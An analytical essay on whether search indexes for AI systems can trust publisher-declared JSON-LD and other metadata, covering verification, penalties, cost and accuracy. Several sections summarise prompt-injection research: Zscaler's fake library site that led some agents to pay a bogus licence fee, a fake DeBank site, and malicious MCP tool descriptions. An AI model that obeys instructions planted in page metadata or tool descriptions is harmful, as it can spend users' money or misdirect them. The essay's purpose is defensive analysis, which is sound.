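An earlier test had the opposite result. *Schema Markup and AI in 2025*, published in October 2025 by searchVIU, a company that sells search-optimisation tools, describes a test of five AI systems on a page of imaginary products with prices in different places. One price was only in a JSON-LD block, and none of the systems found it. This is weak evidence about three of them, because Claude reported no prices at all, even those in plain view, and Perplexity and Google's AI Mode answered from their search indexes instead of fetching the page. The results for ChatGPT and Gemini are more informative, because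 both found prices in the visible text but missed the one in JSON-LD.

ChatGPT's contrasting results don't necessarily contradict each other, since the two tests used different pages and questions and were three months apart. A likely explanation is the format in which ChatGPT received the pages, because plain text usually leaves out JSON-LD and HTML keeps it. A product can also change this format without announcing it. Outsiders can only guess which format a chatbot uses, whereas an index's operator can choose a parser and ensure that the raw JSON-LD block never reaches a model.

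#### Two campaigns with JSON-LD

People trying to mislead AI agents already use JSON-LD, as shown by the sites that Zscaler found and Mascellino reported in July 2026. Zscaler's own report describes two campaigns.

The first was a fake documentation site for a Python library. Its JSON-LD block described the site as a software application and included an offer, the same schema.org type that holds the kettle's price. The offer contained a payment link and a claim that developers had to buy a $3 licence key to get rid of an error message. Text positioned off the screen contained similar instructions. The payment options were also visible in a browser, so the scam was aimed at human developers too.

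Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, removed its spending limit and ran it in a closed test environment with 26 models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler suggests that agents may give structured fields more weight than ordinary page text, though it says this varies between systems. The test can't confirm the idea, because the page had instructions in both the structured fields and the text, and Zscaler doesn't report trying them separately.

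A parser that kept only typed fields would have recorded a software product with a price of 3.00 and the currency code USD. These values are valid and would not have caused a payment. The scam could work only on a model that read the explanation and was able to make payments.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its JSON-LD falsely gave the site's name as DeBank and listed the real company's web address as the publisher, but contained no instruction. Hidden text elsewhere on the page told AI systems to treat the site as the authoritative source and rank it first.

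Zscaler asked the 26 models which sites they could trust for DeBank. None accepted the fake site when they also received the official one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it came with other pages but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. A metadata parser would have kept the hidden instruction out, but it could still have copied the false name and publisher into the index, since both are ordinary-looking free text.

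### Tool descriptions, a similar case

AI agents already depend on another kind of declared metadata, the descriptions of their tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. Whoever supplies a tool also supplies its name and a description in ordinary language. The agent's software loads both into the model's prompt so that the model can select a tool.

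Like the kettle's description, a tool description comes from the supplier, arrives in a named field of a machine-readable format, and can contain any wording. But an index can leave out the kettle's description and still sort kettles by price, while a model has to read tool descriptions to know what the tools do and choose sensibly between them.

Instructions in these descriptions can work. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) built tests from 45 real MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and 353 of their tools. The tests added a tool with a malicious description and recorded whether the model then misused a legitimate tool. Across 20 model settings, this happened in 36.5% of valid trials on average. The malicious tool never had to run, because loading its description was enough. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones resist injected instructions much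 better, so the figure shows that the description field is exposed but probably overstates today's risk.

Wang and colleagues also copied instructions from tests of attacks through a tool's results and put them in tool descriptions, where almost none worked. An instruction that succeeds in one kind of field may fail in another, so a low success rate with borrowed instructions doesn't show that a field is safe.

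Descriptions can also mislead without giving instructions. In *MCPXKIT* (2025), a study of attacks on MCP agents, a tool that described itself as the best option succeeded in more than 70% of trials. Each case had only ten trials, but the result is consistent with what happens with planted claims on web pages. A kettle shop that writes "the best kettle available" in its description does much the same thing, and checking the field's format would not catch it.

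Malicious descriptions seem to have been rare in practice, at least in 2025. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that a search of a public registry of MCP servers found six suspicious tool descriptions. Four were demonstrations of the problem, and the other two could confuse a model about which tool to use.

### Who can write to the field

The kettle reviewer can type in the review box but has no direct access to the shop's JSON-LD. The shop's software generates that block from a template, which fills in the name and price properties from the product database. As long as the template leaves out reviews, a model that reads only the declared metadata instead of the page text never sees what the reviewer wrote.

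Some metadata templates include customer reviews. The sample product on schema.org's *InStock* page, for example, includes the text of two reviews. If a shop follows such a template and a review contains an injected instruction, the shop copies that instruction into its own declared metadata. A parser can skip the review by its property name, but a model that receives the whole block will also read the instruction.

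A badly written template creates a second problem. JSON puts text between quotation marks, so a quotation mark inside a review can end the text early unless the template escapes it. Usually this would only make the block unreadable, but in the worst case part of the review could become a new property, letting a customer change the declared price. This is similar to SQL injection and can be prevented just as reliably, by having a standard JSON library write the block. The shop has to make this fix because the index can't.

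On a marketplace, the distinction between publisher and outsider is less clear. If the kettle is listed on a site with thousands of independent sellers, the site's template produces the JSON-LD, but the seller types the name, description and price. The block looks like the marketplace's own statement, even though the marketplace may only have copied what the seller typed. Trusting metadata from a well-known marketplace when building an index therefore means trusting every seller with an account there.

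Other software on the page may also be able to add structured data. On searchVIU's test page, a script inserted one of the blocks after the page had loaded, and an advertising or analytics script could do the same. An index that parses only the HTML the server sent avoids these blocks, but it also misses legitimate metadata that sites add with scripts. It isn't protected from a plugin that runs on the server, since the plugin's output is already in that HTML.

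None of these measures stops the site's operator, who can write anything in any field. This is a serious limit, because about four-fifths of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were in text that operators controlled, and some of the injections in their combined set were already in structured data. An index that replaced page text with declared descriptions and gave those to a model would block injections from the kettle reviewer but not from the shop. If the index kept only typed fields and had code read them, the shop could no longer give a model instructions through the record, but it could still declare a false price of £4.

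## Can an index tell whether declared metadata is true?

The shop that sells the kettle also writes the kettle's metadata. It knows best whether the declared price is right, but it has a reason to misstate it, because flattering metadata may increase sales. Search engines ran into this problem in the 1990s with the keywords meta tag, one of the first kinds of metadata they read.

### The keywords meta tag

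The meta keywords tag is a line in a page's HTML, not displayed by browsers, where the publisher lists words that describe the page. Search Engine Land's *Meta Keywords Tag 101* cites a draft memo from December 1995 as the earliest authoritative mention it found. The memo presented keywords as a way to catalogue a document completely for indexing software. At a meeting in May 1996, several search engines discussed metadata and agreed on a standard for the description tag, but not for keywords. Infoseek, AltaVista and Inktomi read the keywords tag that year anyway. When Lycos joined them in 1997, four of the seven major crawlers supported it.

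Support for the keywords meta tag then declined. Some publishers repeated one word many times in the tag, and others listed words unrelated to the page. According to ClickZ's *Death of a Meta Tag* (2002), Excite had refused to support the tag for this reason, and Lycos dropped it in 1998. AltaVista followed in July 2002. Its director of internet search, Jon Glick, said repetition and spam had made the tag "an unreliable indication of site content and quality". That left only Inktomi, which had never given the tag much weight.

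A search engine can use a declared field to find pages without letting it decide their order. In August 2007 Search Engine Land put nonsense words that matched no existing page into the keywords meta tag on its home page, waited for four search engines to fetch the new version, and searched for the words. Yahoo and Ask returned the page, but Google and Microsoft didn't. Yahoo gave the tag little weight in ranking, so a publisher gained little by filling it with popular search terms.

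Google (2009) said that its web search ignored the keywords meta tag completely because publishers had filled it with irrelevant words that visitors never saw. A later note on the same page confirms that Google still doesn't support the tag. According to the 2009 statement, Google sometimes showed a page's description meta tag as the search snippet, though the description didn't affect ranking. Google also sold companies a separate search product that could match meta tags. It didn't explain why this product treated them differently, but a likely reason is that employees have little to gain from mislabelling documents for their colleagues.

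The keywords tag was unusually easy to abuse. Publishers could put any words in it, visitors couldn't see them, and adding more took no effort. The kettle's declared price is harder to abuse because the shop also has to show shoppers a price before they pay.

### Seven arguments against honest metadata

The writer Cory Doctorow thought the problem went far beyond one tag. In *Metacrap* (2001), he imagined washing machine makers agreeing on a shared vocabulary for size, price and energy use, so that a shopper could search all their catalogues at once. Schema.org later offered something close to this. Doctorow called a world of complete, reliable metadata "a pipe-dream" and gave seven reasons. Brinkmann found structured data on just over half of crawled pages, so at least some of those reasons must have been weaker than they seemed.

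**People are lazy.** Doctorow predicted that out of ten random songs downloaded from Napster, a file-sharing service, at least one would have no title or artist, even though adding them took a single click. Schema.org largely avoided this problem because publishing systems and their plugins generate much of its markup.

**People are careless.** Doctorow found nine eBay listings for "Plam Pilots", a misspelling of a popular handheld computer, even though each typo lost the seller bids. Guha, Brickley and Macbeth report in *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* that before schema.org, publishers formatted their markup so badly that the programs reading it became as fragile as those that extracted facts from ordinary HTML. Templates now spell the property names correctly, but someone still types each product's name, and the template copies any typo into the metadata.

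People are poor judges of themselves. Families who kept television diaries for the ratings company Nielsen reported watching far more educational programmes than set-top boxes later recorded. Schema.org mostly avoids this problem by asking for facts that a publisher can look up, such as the price of a kettle, rather than judgements, such as whether the kettle is the best.

Metadata vocabularies aren't neutral. A maker of small, efficient washing machines would put energy use first, while a maker of flashy ones would start with colour. Doctorow concluded that competitors would never agree on a common scheme. They didn't have to, because the search companies made most of schema.org's early decisions privately and opened the process to others later. This produced a common vocabulary but didn't remove the bias, since an index can only compare washing machines on properties that someone has chosen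 to define.

Any agreed measure favours whatever scores well on it. If an index sorts kettles by price and boiling time, cheap, fast ones will do well even if they break within a year. Completeness of metadata can become a measure too. Google tells publishers in its *General structured data guidelines* that it takes additional properties into account when ranking rich results.

**There is more than one way to describe something.** Doctorow's example is a person watching cartoons who insists that he is studying cultural anthropology. Schema.org lets publishers describe a thing in detail instead of requiring a shared identifier for it, so an index has to work out whether two shops are describing the same kettle. The `sameAs` property, which links an item to a well-known page about it, would help, but Guha and colleagues report that few publishers had adopted it.

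Publishers compete, and some will falsify their metadata if that pays. Schema.org's success doesn't answer this argument and may even strengthen it, because publishers have a reason to falsify a field only if a search engine reads it. Guha and colleagues expected applications to clean up and reconcile the data before using it, but their lessons from the project don't cover catching dishonest publishers.

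Doctorow preferred metadata that software observes, such as the number of links to a page, because a page's author can't simply declare it. But people learned to fake links too, and Google's spam policies now ban buying links, trading them and placing them in forum comments, among other practices. Observed evidence is harder to fake than a line of JSON-LD, but it becomes less reliable once people can profit from faking it.

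### References that were only in the metadata

Scholarly publishing has a well-documented case of false metadata. When a publisher registers an article with Crossref, it usually deposits the article's reference list too. Services such as Dimensions and OpenAlex use these lists to count citations, and universities and funders use the counts to judge researchers. Crossref says it doesn't "curate or clean up the metadata in any way", so the counts depend on what publishers submit.

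In May 2022, researchers noticed a journal article that had 107 citations less than two months after publication but only 62 downloads. The articles that supposedly cited it didn't mention it. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the citations to three journals from one publisher, Technoscience Academy. The false references existed only in the metadata, where a reader of the articles would never see them.

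They subtracted the number of references on each article's web page from the number registered with Crossref. One article listed 7 references but had 47 in Crossref, so the publisher had added 40. Across 3,506 articles, they found 5,978 extra references, or 9.1% of the 65,836 registered, all in 230 articles. Two researchers together received more than 4,600 of the extra citations.

Counting references is a crude test because it doesn't check which references are listed. For the same article, Dimensions listed 13 references, all of them false, and omitted the 7 real ones. A count would show only 6 extra references. Extra references weren't always dishonest. One article's 27 references each appeared four times in Crossref, apparently because of a clerical error. Dimensions also lacked at least 24,712 of the 60,635 references on the articles' pages.

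A larger case came to light in July 2024, when a reader pointed out an April article in the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology* that already had 237 citations. In *Detection of metadata manipulations*, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) found 80,205 sneaked references, all to the journal itself, in the records of 2,782 of its articles. One article received 6,059 undue citations, and some of these reached public citation counts. Dimensions credited it with about 1,700 citations and OpenAlex with about 1,800.

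This time the researchers compared the wording of references. One method extracted the reference list from each PDF, found its last entry in the Crossref list, and treated whatever came after it as suspicious. It needed corrections specific to this journal because the extraction tool often missed entries. The other method was simpler:

1. Extract all the text from the article's PDF.
2. Take each reference in the Crossref record and find the passage in the PDF that resembles it most.
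3. Score the resemblance from 0 to 100 according to how many characters would have to change.
4. If the score is below 60, treat the reference as sneaked.

The two totals differed by 0.9%. The second method does not require a language model or any judgement about meaning, so an instruction injected into the PDF would not affect it.

The check worked well on one journal but not on the literature as a whole. Besançon and colleagues compared the lengths of reference lists for about 47.2 million articles and found roughly 4.2 million, or 9%, whose PDFs seemed to contain fewer references than their metadata. The extraction tool had missed some references, others were in separate attachments, and formats varied too much for reliable matching. The researchers therefore couldn't tell which articles had been manipulated, and the extent of the practice is still unknown.

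A mismatch also doesn't show whether anyone intended it. A journal of laser dentistry had registered exactly 155 references for every article, apparently because someone kept pasting each new list over a longer old one. For the 80,205 references, the researchers couldn't establish intent from the data alone. Crossref asked the publisher, whose replies made clear that the manipulation was deliberate, and then began revoking the publisher's membership.

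### What ordinary code can check

An index can apply the same idea to the kettle page by comparing the declared values with the text that visitors see. The search engines' rules make this easier. Google tells publishers not to add structured data about information that users can't see, even if it is accurate. If every shop followed that rule, every declared fact would also appear on the visible page.

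| Declared field | What code can do | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Look for the same number in the visible text | A number that belongs to another product, or a charge that appears only at the checkout |
| Availability | Look for fixed phrases, such as "out of stock" | A kettle that the shop advertises but can't deliver |
| Date of last change | Compare the page with an earlier stored copy | A trivial edit that makes an old page look new |
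| Average rating | Recalculate it from the visible star ratings | An average of fake reviews |
| Reference list | Search for each reference in the article | An irrelevant reference that the article does contain |
| Description | Look for the same wording on the page | A false sentence that appears in both places |

Google already checks whether the prices shops submit to Merchant Center match those on their websites. On its *How to fix* page for mismatched prices, Google warns that a shop may lose its account over a mismatch, but also lists innocent causes, such as a price that changed between two updates. Once the shop has corrected its data, Google crawls the products again. In its *How to fix* instructions for in-store listings, Google promises to lift the suspension if the prices now match.

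This check can miss errors, and a similar check by any other index could miss them too. Google uses a page's structured data to help it find the price there. If a shop generates both its product feed and its JSON-LD from one database, the two will agree even when the database is wrong. The comparison is more informative if the second value comes from what a shopper sees on the page, and more informative still if it comes from the basket at checkout.

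Free text is much harder to check. Suppose the kettle's JSON-LD describes "a steel kettle that switches itself off", while the visible page mentions a stainless body and automatic shut-off. The two agree, but a program that compares characters would find little resemblance. Requiring identical wording would prevent this false mismatch and force the publisher to show visitors whatever it declares. But a publisher could still inject an instruction by putting it in both places.

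Comparing the meanings takes a language model, which would have to read the page, including the reviewer's passage. An index that adopted declared metadata to avoid such text would be exposed to it again. Restricting the model's answer to "match" or "mismatch" wouldn't help much, since a dishonest shop needs to change only that one answer.

A safer arrangement is to run the model on a small sample of pages, separately from the index, and use its answers only to choose which sites a person should inspect. A misled model could then let a bad site escape inspection, but it couldn't change a record. Google's tools have a similar limit. They catch most technical errors in markup, but Google describes its quality guidelines, which cover misleading content, as "not easily testable using an automated tool".

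### Registers, inspections and signatures

Comparing a page with its metadata shows only whether the two agree. To find out whether the kettle won a safety award, an index needs a source that the shop doesn't control, such as the awarding body's list of winners. Code can look up the product in that list without reading the page.

The register has to get its data from someone other than the publisher being checked. Crossref is separate from the journals, but it stored the false references that publishers sent, and Dimensions and OpenAlex then repeated some of them. Someone who found one of these citations in all three databases would still have been relying on one publisher's claim. A product catalogue that manufacturers or sellers fill in themselves would have the same problem.

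Code can check a claim about identity by looking for confirmation from the other party. HTTP Archive gives the example of Mastodon, a social network that uses the link attribute `rel=me` to verify links. When a user's profile links to a website, Mastodon marks the link as verified if the website links back. A similar test would have exposed the fake DeBank site, because the real DeBank had no reason to link to an impostor.

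People can check claims that code can't, but only for a small sample. If 1% of a shop's declared prices are false, an inspector who checks 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Checking 300 raises the chance to about 95%. Random sampling works well for estimating the error rate of a whole index, but it is unlikely to find one dishonest shop among millions. Both citation cases were discovered because someone noticed an implausible number, so an index should have its inspectors check outliers first. Text that is invisible on the screen also can't fool human inspectors, though they may believe false claims that are well written.

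A digital signature can show who signed the metadata, but not whether it is true. The shop uses a private key to calculate a code, the signature, from the exact contents of its JSON-LD block. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the block and that it hasn't changed since. The encrypted connection between a browser and a website already shows which site sent a page, but only while the page is being delivered. A signature stays with the block when another service copies it, so an index that receives the kettle's details through a marketplace could tell whether they came from the manufacturer.

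None of this makes the price correct, because a shop can sign a false price, and a plugin with access to the shop's signing system could get its own additions signed. In the citation cases the publisher had registered the false references, so a signature on them would have been valid. The signature would still have had some use as evidence, because a publisher can't easily deny a statement it has signed.

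### The search engines' rules

Search engines rely heavily on penalties because they can't verify most of what publishers declare. Google began sending notices about "spammy structured markup" in February 2014, shortly after removing 15% of rich results to raise their quality, as Search Engine Land's *Google's Latest Manual Action Penalty* reported. The notices covered markup that was invisible to users, irrelevant or misleading.

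Google's current guidelines also ban fake reviews, impersonation and misrepresentation of who owns a site. If Google's staff find a violation, they can impose a manual action, which makes the page ineligible for rich results but doesn't change its position in ordinary search results. If they penalized the kettle shop for false markup, it would lose the stars and price beside its link. By July 2026 Google had extended the rules to reviews that customers wrote for money or discounts without saying so, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Review Guidelines And Warns Of Manual Actions*. The ban applies to the visible page and its structured data.

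Google's general spam policies have heavier penalties. A site that hides text from visitors or shows search engines different content can drop in the rankings or disappear from them. On 15 May 2026 Google made clear that these policies also apply to its AI-generated answers. According to Schwartz, in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the definition of spam used to cover attempts to make content rank highly, and it now also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

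The change removed an ambiguity that had existed since Google launched AI Overviews widely in 2024, but it introduced no new rules. PPC Land (2026) describes how companies published lists that ranked themselves first, sometimes on their own websites, and AI Overviews repeated the claims. Google's guidance now discourages such "inauthentic mentions", though it is unclear how its systems will distinguish them from genuine recommendations.

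Enforcement may take years. In March 2024, Google announced a policy against third-party content that exploits a well-known site's reputation. It began enforcing the policy by hand that May but was still developing automated detection in 2025. Its work against paid and artificial links took longer, starting with manual penalties, followed by the Penguin update in 2012 and a newer detection system in 2022. PPC Land expects the rules on AI answers to follow a similar course.

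Microsoft's Bing has had a rule specifically about prompt injection since mid-2024. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes its warning that violations can lead to "demotion or even delisting". In February 2026 Search Engine Journal reported that Microsoft had expanded the brief rule into a full section covering attempts to interfere with the language models behind Bing and its Copilot assistant. The original rule forbids publishers to add prompt injections to their pages, so it fits a shop that hides an instruction in its own description better than a shop whose customer put one in a review, although the second shop would also lose its place in the results.

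### Cheap domains and cloaking

Penalties are one of the better arguments for relying on declared metadata. The shop is responsible for its JSON-LD, while the kettle review may be anonymous. A shop that ranks well in search results risks losing that position if it is caught lying, so it has a reason to be honest even about facts that anyone is unlikely to check.

The threat of removal from an index can deter an established shop from lying, but it has almost no effect on a throwaway site. To use invented figures, suppose an index catches 5% of false declarations and removes every site it catches. A shop that earns £50,000 a year from the index loses £2,500 on average when it lies, which is probably more than it would gain from a false price. Someone who has just registered a domain for £10 loses 50 pence on average, and can register another the next day.

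Google's spam policies reflect this problem. They ban running networks of near-identical sites and buying expired domains to exploit their old reputations. One of Google's examples is casino content on the former site of an elementary school. PPC Land points out that the policies also cover people who respond to a penalty by moving the same content to a new site. But that rule is useful only if Google can recognise that the same people are behind the new site.

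An index can reduce the appeal of new domains by giving them little weight until they have a record of accurate declarations, but honest new shops would have to wait too. Another approach is to require an account, as Merchant Center does, or membership, as Crossref does. Crossref could question the publisher behind the sneaked references and threaten to expel it because the two had a direct relationship, though the publisher had been adding false references for about eight months before Crossref contacted it. An index of the open web has no such relationship with most of the sites it covers.

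Cloaking can defeat the consistency checks. A dishonest shop could send the index's crawler a page that gives a price of £4 in both the JSON-LD and the visible text, while human visitors see £40. To catch this, the index has to fetch some pages again while appearing to be an ordinary visitor, then compare the declared and visible values in the two copies. Code can do the comparison, but a mismatch doesn't prove cloaking, because prices can legitimately differ between countries or change between visits. The shop may also recognise the second request if it comes from a data centre. A test purchase from a home connection would be more reliable, but far too slow for more than a few suspicious shops.

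The rule against cloaking may also apply to publishers who are trying to help. According to PPC Land, Google and Bing signalled in February 2026 that they would treat separate Markdown pages made for AI crawlers as cloaking. The openly linked Markdown copies in version 2 of the llms.txt proposal are easier to defend than copies that only crawlers receive, but either way an index has a second version of the page to check.

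A small index has much less power to punish than Google, because a shop would hardly notice being removed from it. But it can benefit from Google's penalties if it reads the same structured data. A shop that publishes one JSON-LD block for everyone can't give the small index a false price without also giving it to Google and risking a penalty that would hurt. This doesn't protect the index if the shop cloaks, serving different data to different crawlers, or if the index relies on files that the large search engines don't use, such as llms.txt.

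## What does an index gain and lose by relying on declared metadata?

An index that copies the kettle's price from JSON-LD doesn't pay for a model to read the page, and the reviewer's passage can't influence the record. But the index misses every page without usable markup and every fact the shop didn't declare. How worthwhile this tradeoff is depends on what the index would otherwise use to read the page, which doesn't have to be a language model.

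### Accuracy and cost per page

Pinterest, whose app shows prices from shops' websites, has published the most direct comparison. In *Cross-Domain Web Information Extraction at Pinterest*, Farag, Halina and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of extracting product details from 1,217 pages on 1,015 sites, using values that trained staff had labelled on the visible pages. The table gives the sale price results. Precision is the share of extracted prices that were correct, and recall falls when a method fails to find a price that the page shows.

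| Method | Precision | Recall | Cost per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| schema.org data | 90% | 81% | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini reading plain text | 94% | 99% | $2,027 |
| A small classifier using the page's layout | over 96% | 100% | $7.90 |

About one in ten declared prices was wrong, and many pages declared none. Some errors were probably unintentional, since a shop's template might declare the pre-discount price. The researchers tried to include an out-of-stock product from each site, so an ordinary crawl might have a different error rate.

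Pinterest's software loads the page in a browser and records the position, size and style of each visible piece of text. The classifier then scores everything that looks like a price, using clues such as a line through the old price. It isn't a language model, so it can't follow the reviewer's instruction, though a dishonest shop could still fool it by displaying a false price in large type. Farag and colleagues didn't test attacks. The classifier also handles only the fields it was trained on, and it can't tell US dollars from Canadian dollars, while GPT models could often do so from an address on the page.

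At these rates, extracting prices from 100 million pages would cost about $200,000 with GPT-4o-mini and $790 with the classifier. The ratio is about 260, which is large but well below the 1,000 that Farag and colleagues state. The GPT prices date from February 2025, and specialised models can be much cheaper. *Scaling E-Commerce Attribute Extraction with Parallel Decoding* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to extract product attributes from catalogue text. It was 85% accurate, about the same as the large model it learned from, and cost 92% less to run. A similar saving would reduce the $200,000 to about $16,000. However, models of that size were the easiest to mislead in Khodayari and colleagues' tests.

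### Freshness

A declared price isn't necessarily newer than a visible one, because a crawler receives both in the same response. Google warns shops that prices can change several times a day during big sales, and that its automatic corrections happen only when it crawls the page. Metadata can help an index stay current indirectly, because extracting it takes very little computation, which lets the index process each page more often. The index still has to fetch the page each time, and if the shop's JSON-LD is out of date, it copies the old price again.

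A product feed can be fresher than a page's visible text or its declared metadata, because the shop can send a new price as soon as it changes. A feed requires a direct relationship between the shop and the index, which most small indexes don't have.

### Does structured data lead to better answers?

Indexes also supply information to models that answer questions, and structured data might make those answers better. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, tested this at the University of Mannheim with four simulated shops, 4,421 real product offers and 91 shopping tasks. Four models attempted the tasks through four kinds of access:

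- **HTML:** the agent browses the shops' pages, clicking links and filling in forms.
- **Crawled text:** the agent searches an index of text extracted from the pages, without menus or markup.
- **MCP:** the agent calls search and checkout functions that each shop defines in its own way.
- **NLWeb:** the agent sends each shop a question in ordinary language and receives records in the schema.org vocabulary.

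The table shows averages over the four models. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 when the agent returns exactly the right products. Vague requests have loose requirements, such as a compact keyboard for working away from a desk.

| Access | F1, all tasks | F1, vague requests | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.67 | 0.63 | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 s |
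| Crawled text | 0.77 | 0.61 | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 0.75 | 0.59 | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 0.66 | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 s |

Agents did about as well with crawled text as with schema.org records. Most of the improvement over HTML therefore seems to come from sparing agents the browsing, which an index can do without any work by the shops. NLWeb did slightly better on vague requests, but there were only 19 of them.

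NLWeb scored 0.60 at finding the cheapest product, compared with 0.68 for crawled text, although labelled prices ought to help most with that task. This is probably because the models did the comparing themselves. They often chose slightly overpriced offers, and some treated "more than" or "less than" as "equal to". Ordinary code doesn't make those mistakes with a typed price, so the experiment probably understates what structured data can do in an index that sorts with code. On the other hand, the simulated shops gave every product a complete and honest record, which real shops don't.

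Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*, tested whether adding JSON-LD to a page improves a model's answers about it. They asked 349 questions about 158 items from a blog, a legal funding company, a tourist region and an outdoor gear shop. For each question, a search system retrieved ten documents and a model answered from them. A second model scored the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

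| Form of the pages | All questions | Outdoor-gear shop | Tourist region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HTML | 3.62 | 4.92 | 2.19 |
| HTML with JSON-LD | 3.89 | 4.89 | 2.33 |
| Enhanced page | 4.69 | 4.91 | 4.92 |

JSON-LD alone made little difference. In the paper's question-by-question comparison, the gain was 0.17 points, even smaller than the difference between the averages. But the search system indexed only about the first 20,000 characters of each page, and the JSON-LD typically began around character 18,500, so the system often cut off much of it. The result applies to pipelines that treat JSON-LD as more page text, and it is little guide to how a parser that reads the block separately would perform.

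The enhanced pages improved accuracy by 29.6%, but they added information as well as structure. They described each item in ordinary sentences and included facts, such as a restaurant's opening hours, that the plain page only linked to. The outdoor-gear shop already displayed its prices and descriptions, and the enhanced pages made no difference there. Enhancing the kettle page would probably make no difference either.

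There are also reasons to discount the 29.6%. Volpini and colleagues work for WordLift, which provides the platform behind the enhanced pages. The reference answers came from the same data as those pages, which they acknowledge may have favoured the enhanced format. Letting an agent follow links also raised the plain pages' score to 4.36, so following links can partly replace markup added by the publisher.

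The enhanced format has a security risk that the study doesn't measure. Each page includes instructions meant to help AI agents, but a pipeline can benefit from them only if its model follows instructions it finds on the page, which is the behaviour that prompt injection exploits.

Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, ran browsing agents 150 times on an ordinary version of a prototype shop and 150 times on a version designed for agents. The agents fully completed their tasks in 74 runs on the ordinary version and 134 runs on the agent version, where they also needed about 30% fewer steps. But the agent version had clearer button labels and extra pages of evidence as well as JSON-LD, so the results don't show how much the metadata contributed.

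### What publishers get in return

An index that depends on metadata needs publishers to keep supplying it. Rich search results gave them a reason to adopt schema.org, and many marketers now say that the markup also gets pages cited in AI answers. Linehan (2026) found in *We Tracked 1,885 Pages Adding Schema. AI Citations Barely Moved* that, in a sample of 6 million URLs, pages cited by AI systems were almost three times as likely to have JSON-LD as uncited pages. This doesn't show that the markup caused the citations, because well-run sites tend to have both good content and structured data.

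Ahrefs therefore followed 1,885 pages that added JSON-LD between August 2025 and March 2026. It matched each one with three pages, drawn from a pool of 4,000, that were on other sites, had similar numbers of citations and had never used JSON-LD. It then counted citations in the 30 days before and after the markup was added, and subtracted the change in the matched pages from the change in the pages with new markup to remove trends that affected both groups. In Google's AI Mode, for example, citations of the pages with new markup rose by 43%, but the matched pages gained almost as much.

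| AI system | Change in citations compared with matched pages |
|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | −4.6% |
| Google AI Mode | +2.4% |
| ChatGPT | +2.2% |

The two increases are small enough to be chance. The decrease is statistically significant, but citations of both groups were already falling, and Linehan can't say whether the markup caused the difference. Publishers often change other things when they add markup. The study also combined all types of schema.org data, so a benefit from one type could be hidden in the average.

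The main objection is to the choice of pages, which all had at least 100 citations in AI Overviews before they added JSON-LD. Williams-Cook argues in Search Engine Journal that this is the worst group to test, because AI systems already recognise these sites. Structured data is supposed to help a system identify a company it doesn't yet recognise, such as a new kettle shop with a common name, and he says nobody has properly tested that case. Linehan acknowledges the same limit.

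The study is good evidence that an already popular page won't quickly gain citations by adding JSON-LD. It doesn't measure accuracy, so the markup could still help an index record the right price. But if shops learn that markup doesn't bring them more citations in AI search, they have less reason to maintain the data the index needs.

### What a fixed vocabulary can't express

An index that keeps only typed fields discards the text of product reviews. A shopper might need that text to find out which kettle is quiet enough to use while a baby sleeps in the next room, because an average rating doesn't include that information.

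Some questions need a field that nobody planned for. Someone with a caravan needs a kettle that runs on a weak electricity supply, and the shop may mention this only in its description, where a model reading the page could find it. Vedula and colleagues also use models to build the list of fields. Their system works out which attributes shoppers use to compare products in each category, then extracts those attributes from the catalogue text. An index could have a person approve such a list and then enforce the types with code. Choosing the fields still takes work, as Jacob and colleagues found when they needed considerable testing to settle on the fields for their bug-fixing agent.

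A vocabulary can also lose distinctions that the publisher made. Under the conversion rules in Google's *Allow Merchant Center to update product information automatically*, a product marked `InStoreOnly` becomes out of stock. That makes sense for online orders, but a local shopper could wrongly conclude that a nearby store doesn't have the product.

The most serious gap is a fact the publisher leaves out. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the kettle because it can overheat. The shop puts a notice at the top of the page, but its template has no field for recalls, so the JSON-LD still lists a price of £40 and the status `InStock`. Each declared value may be correct, yet the record could lead someone to buy a dangerous kettle. A person reading the page would see the notice, and a model probably would too. Adding a recall field to the vocabulary would help only if the shop filled it in, and the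 shop might choose not to so that it could sell its remaining stock.

Reading the whole page doesn't help if the fact isn't there. The pilot study *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes a resort whose booking page gave a nightly rate and included a mandatory charge, but didn't mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell whether it could afford the room. The study's automated check of 330 merchants with online stores could determine the full cost of a purchase at only 18, partly because many sites gave the program little to assess. Only 115 provided enough evidence to be ranked.

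### Who is left out, and who decides

By Brinkmann's count, about half of crawled pages have no structured data, and an index that required it would lose them all. Whether a page has markup doesn't depend only on the publisher's size. A one-person shop on a hosted platform may get product markup automatically, whereas a retired engineer's hand-written page on repairing kettles has none. The requirement therefore favours sites built on recent commercial software and can exclude people who have nothing to sell.

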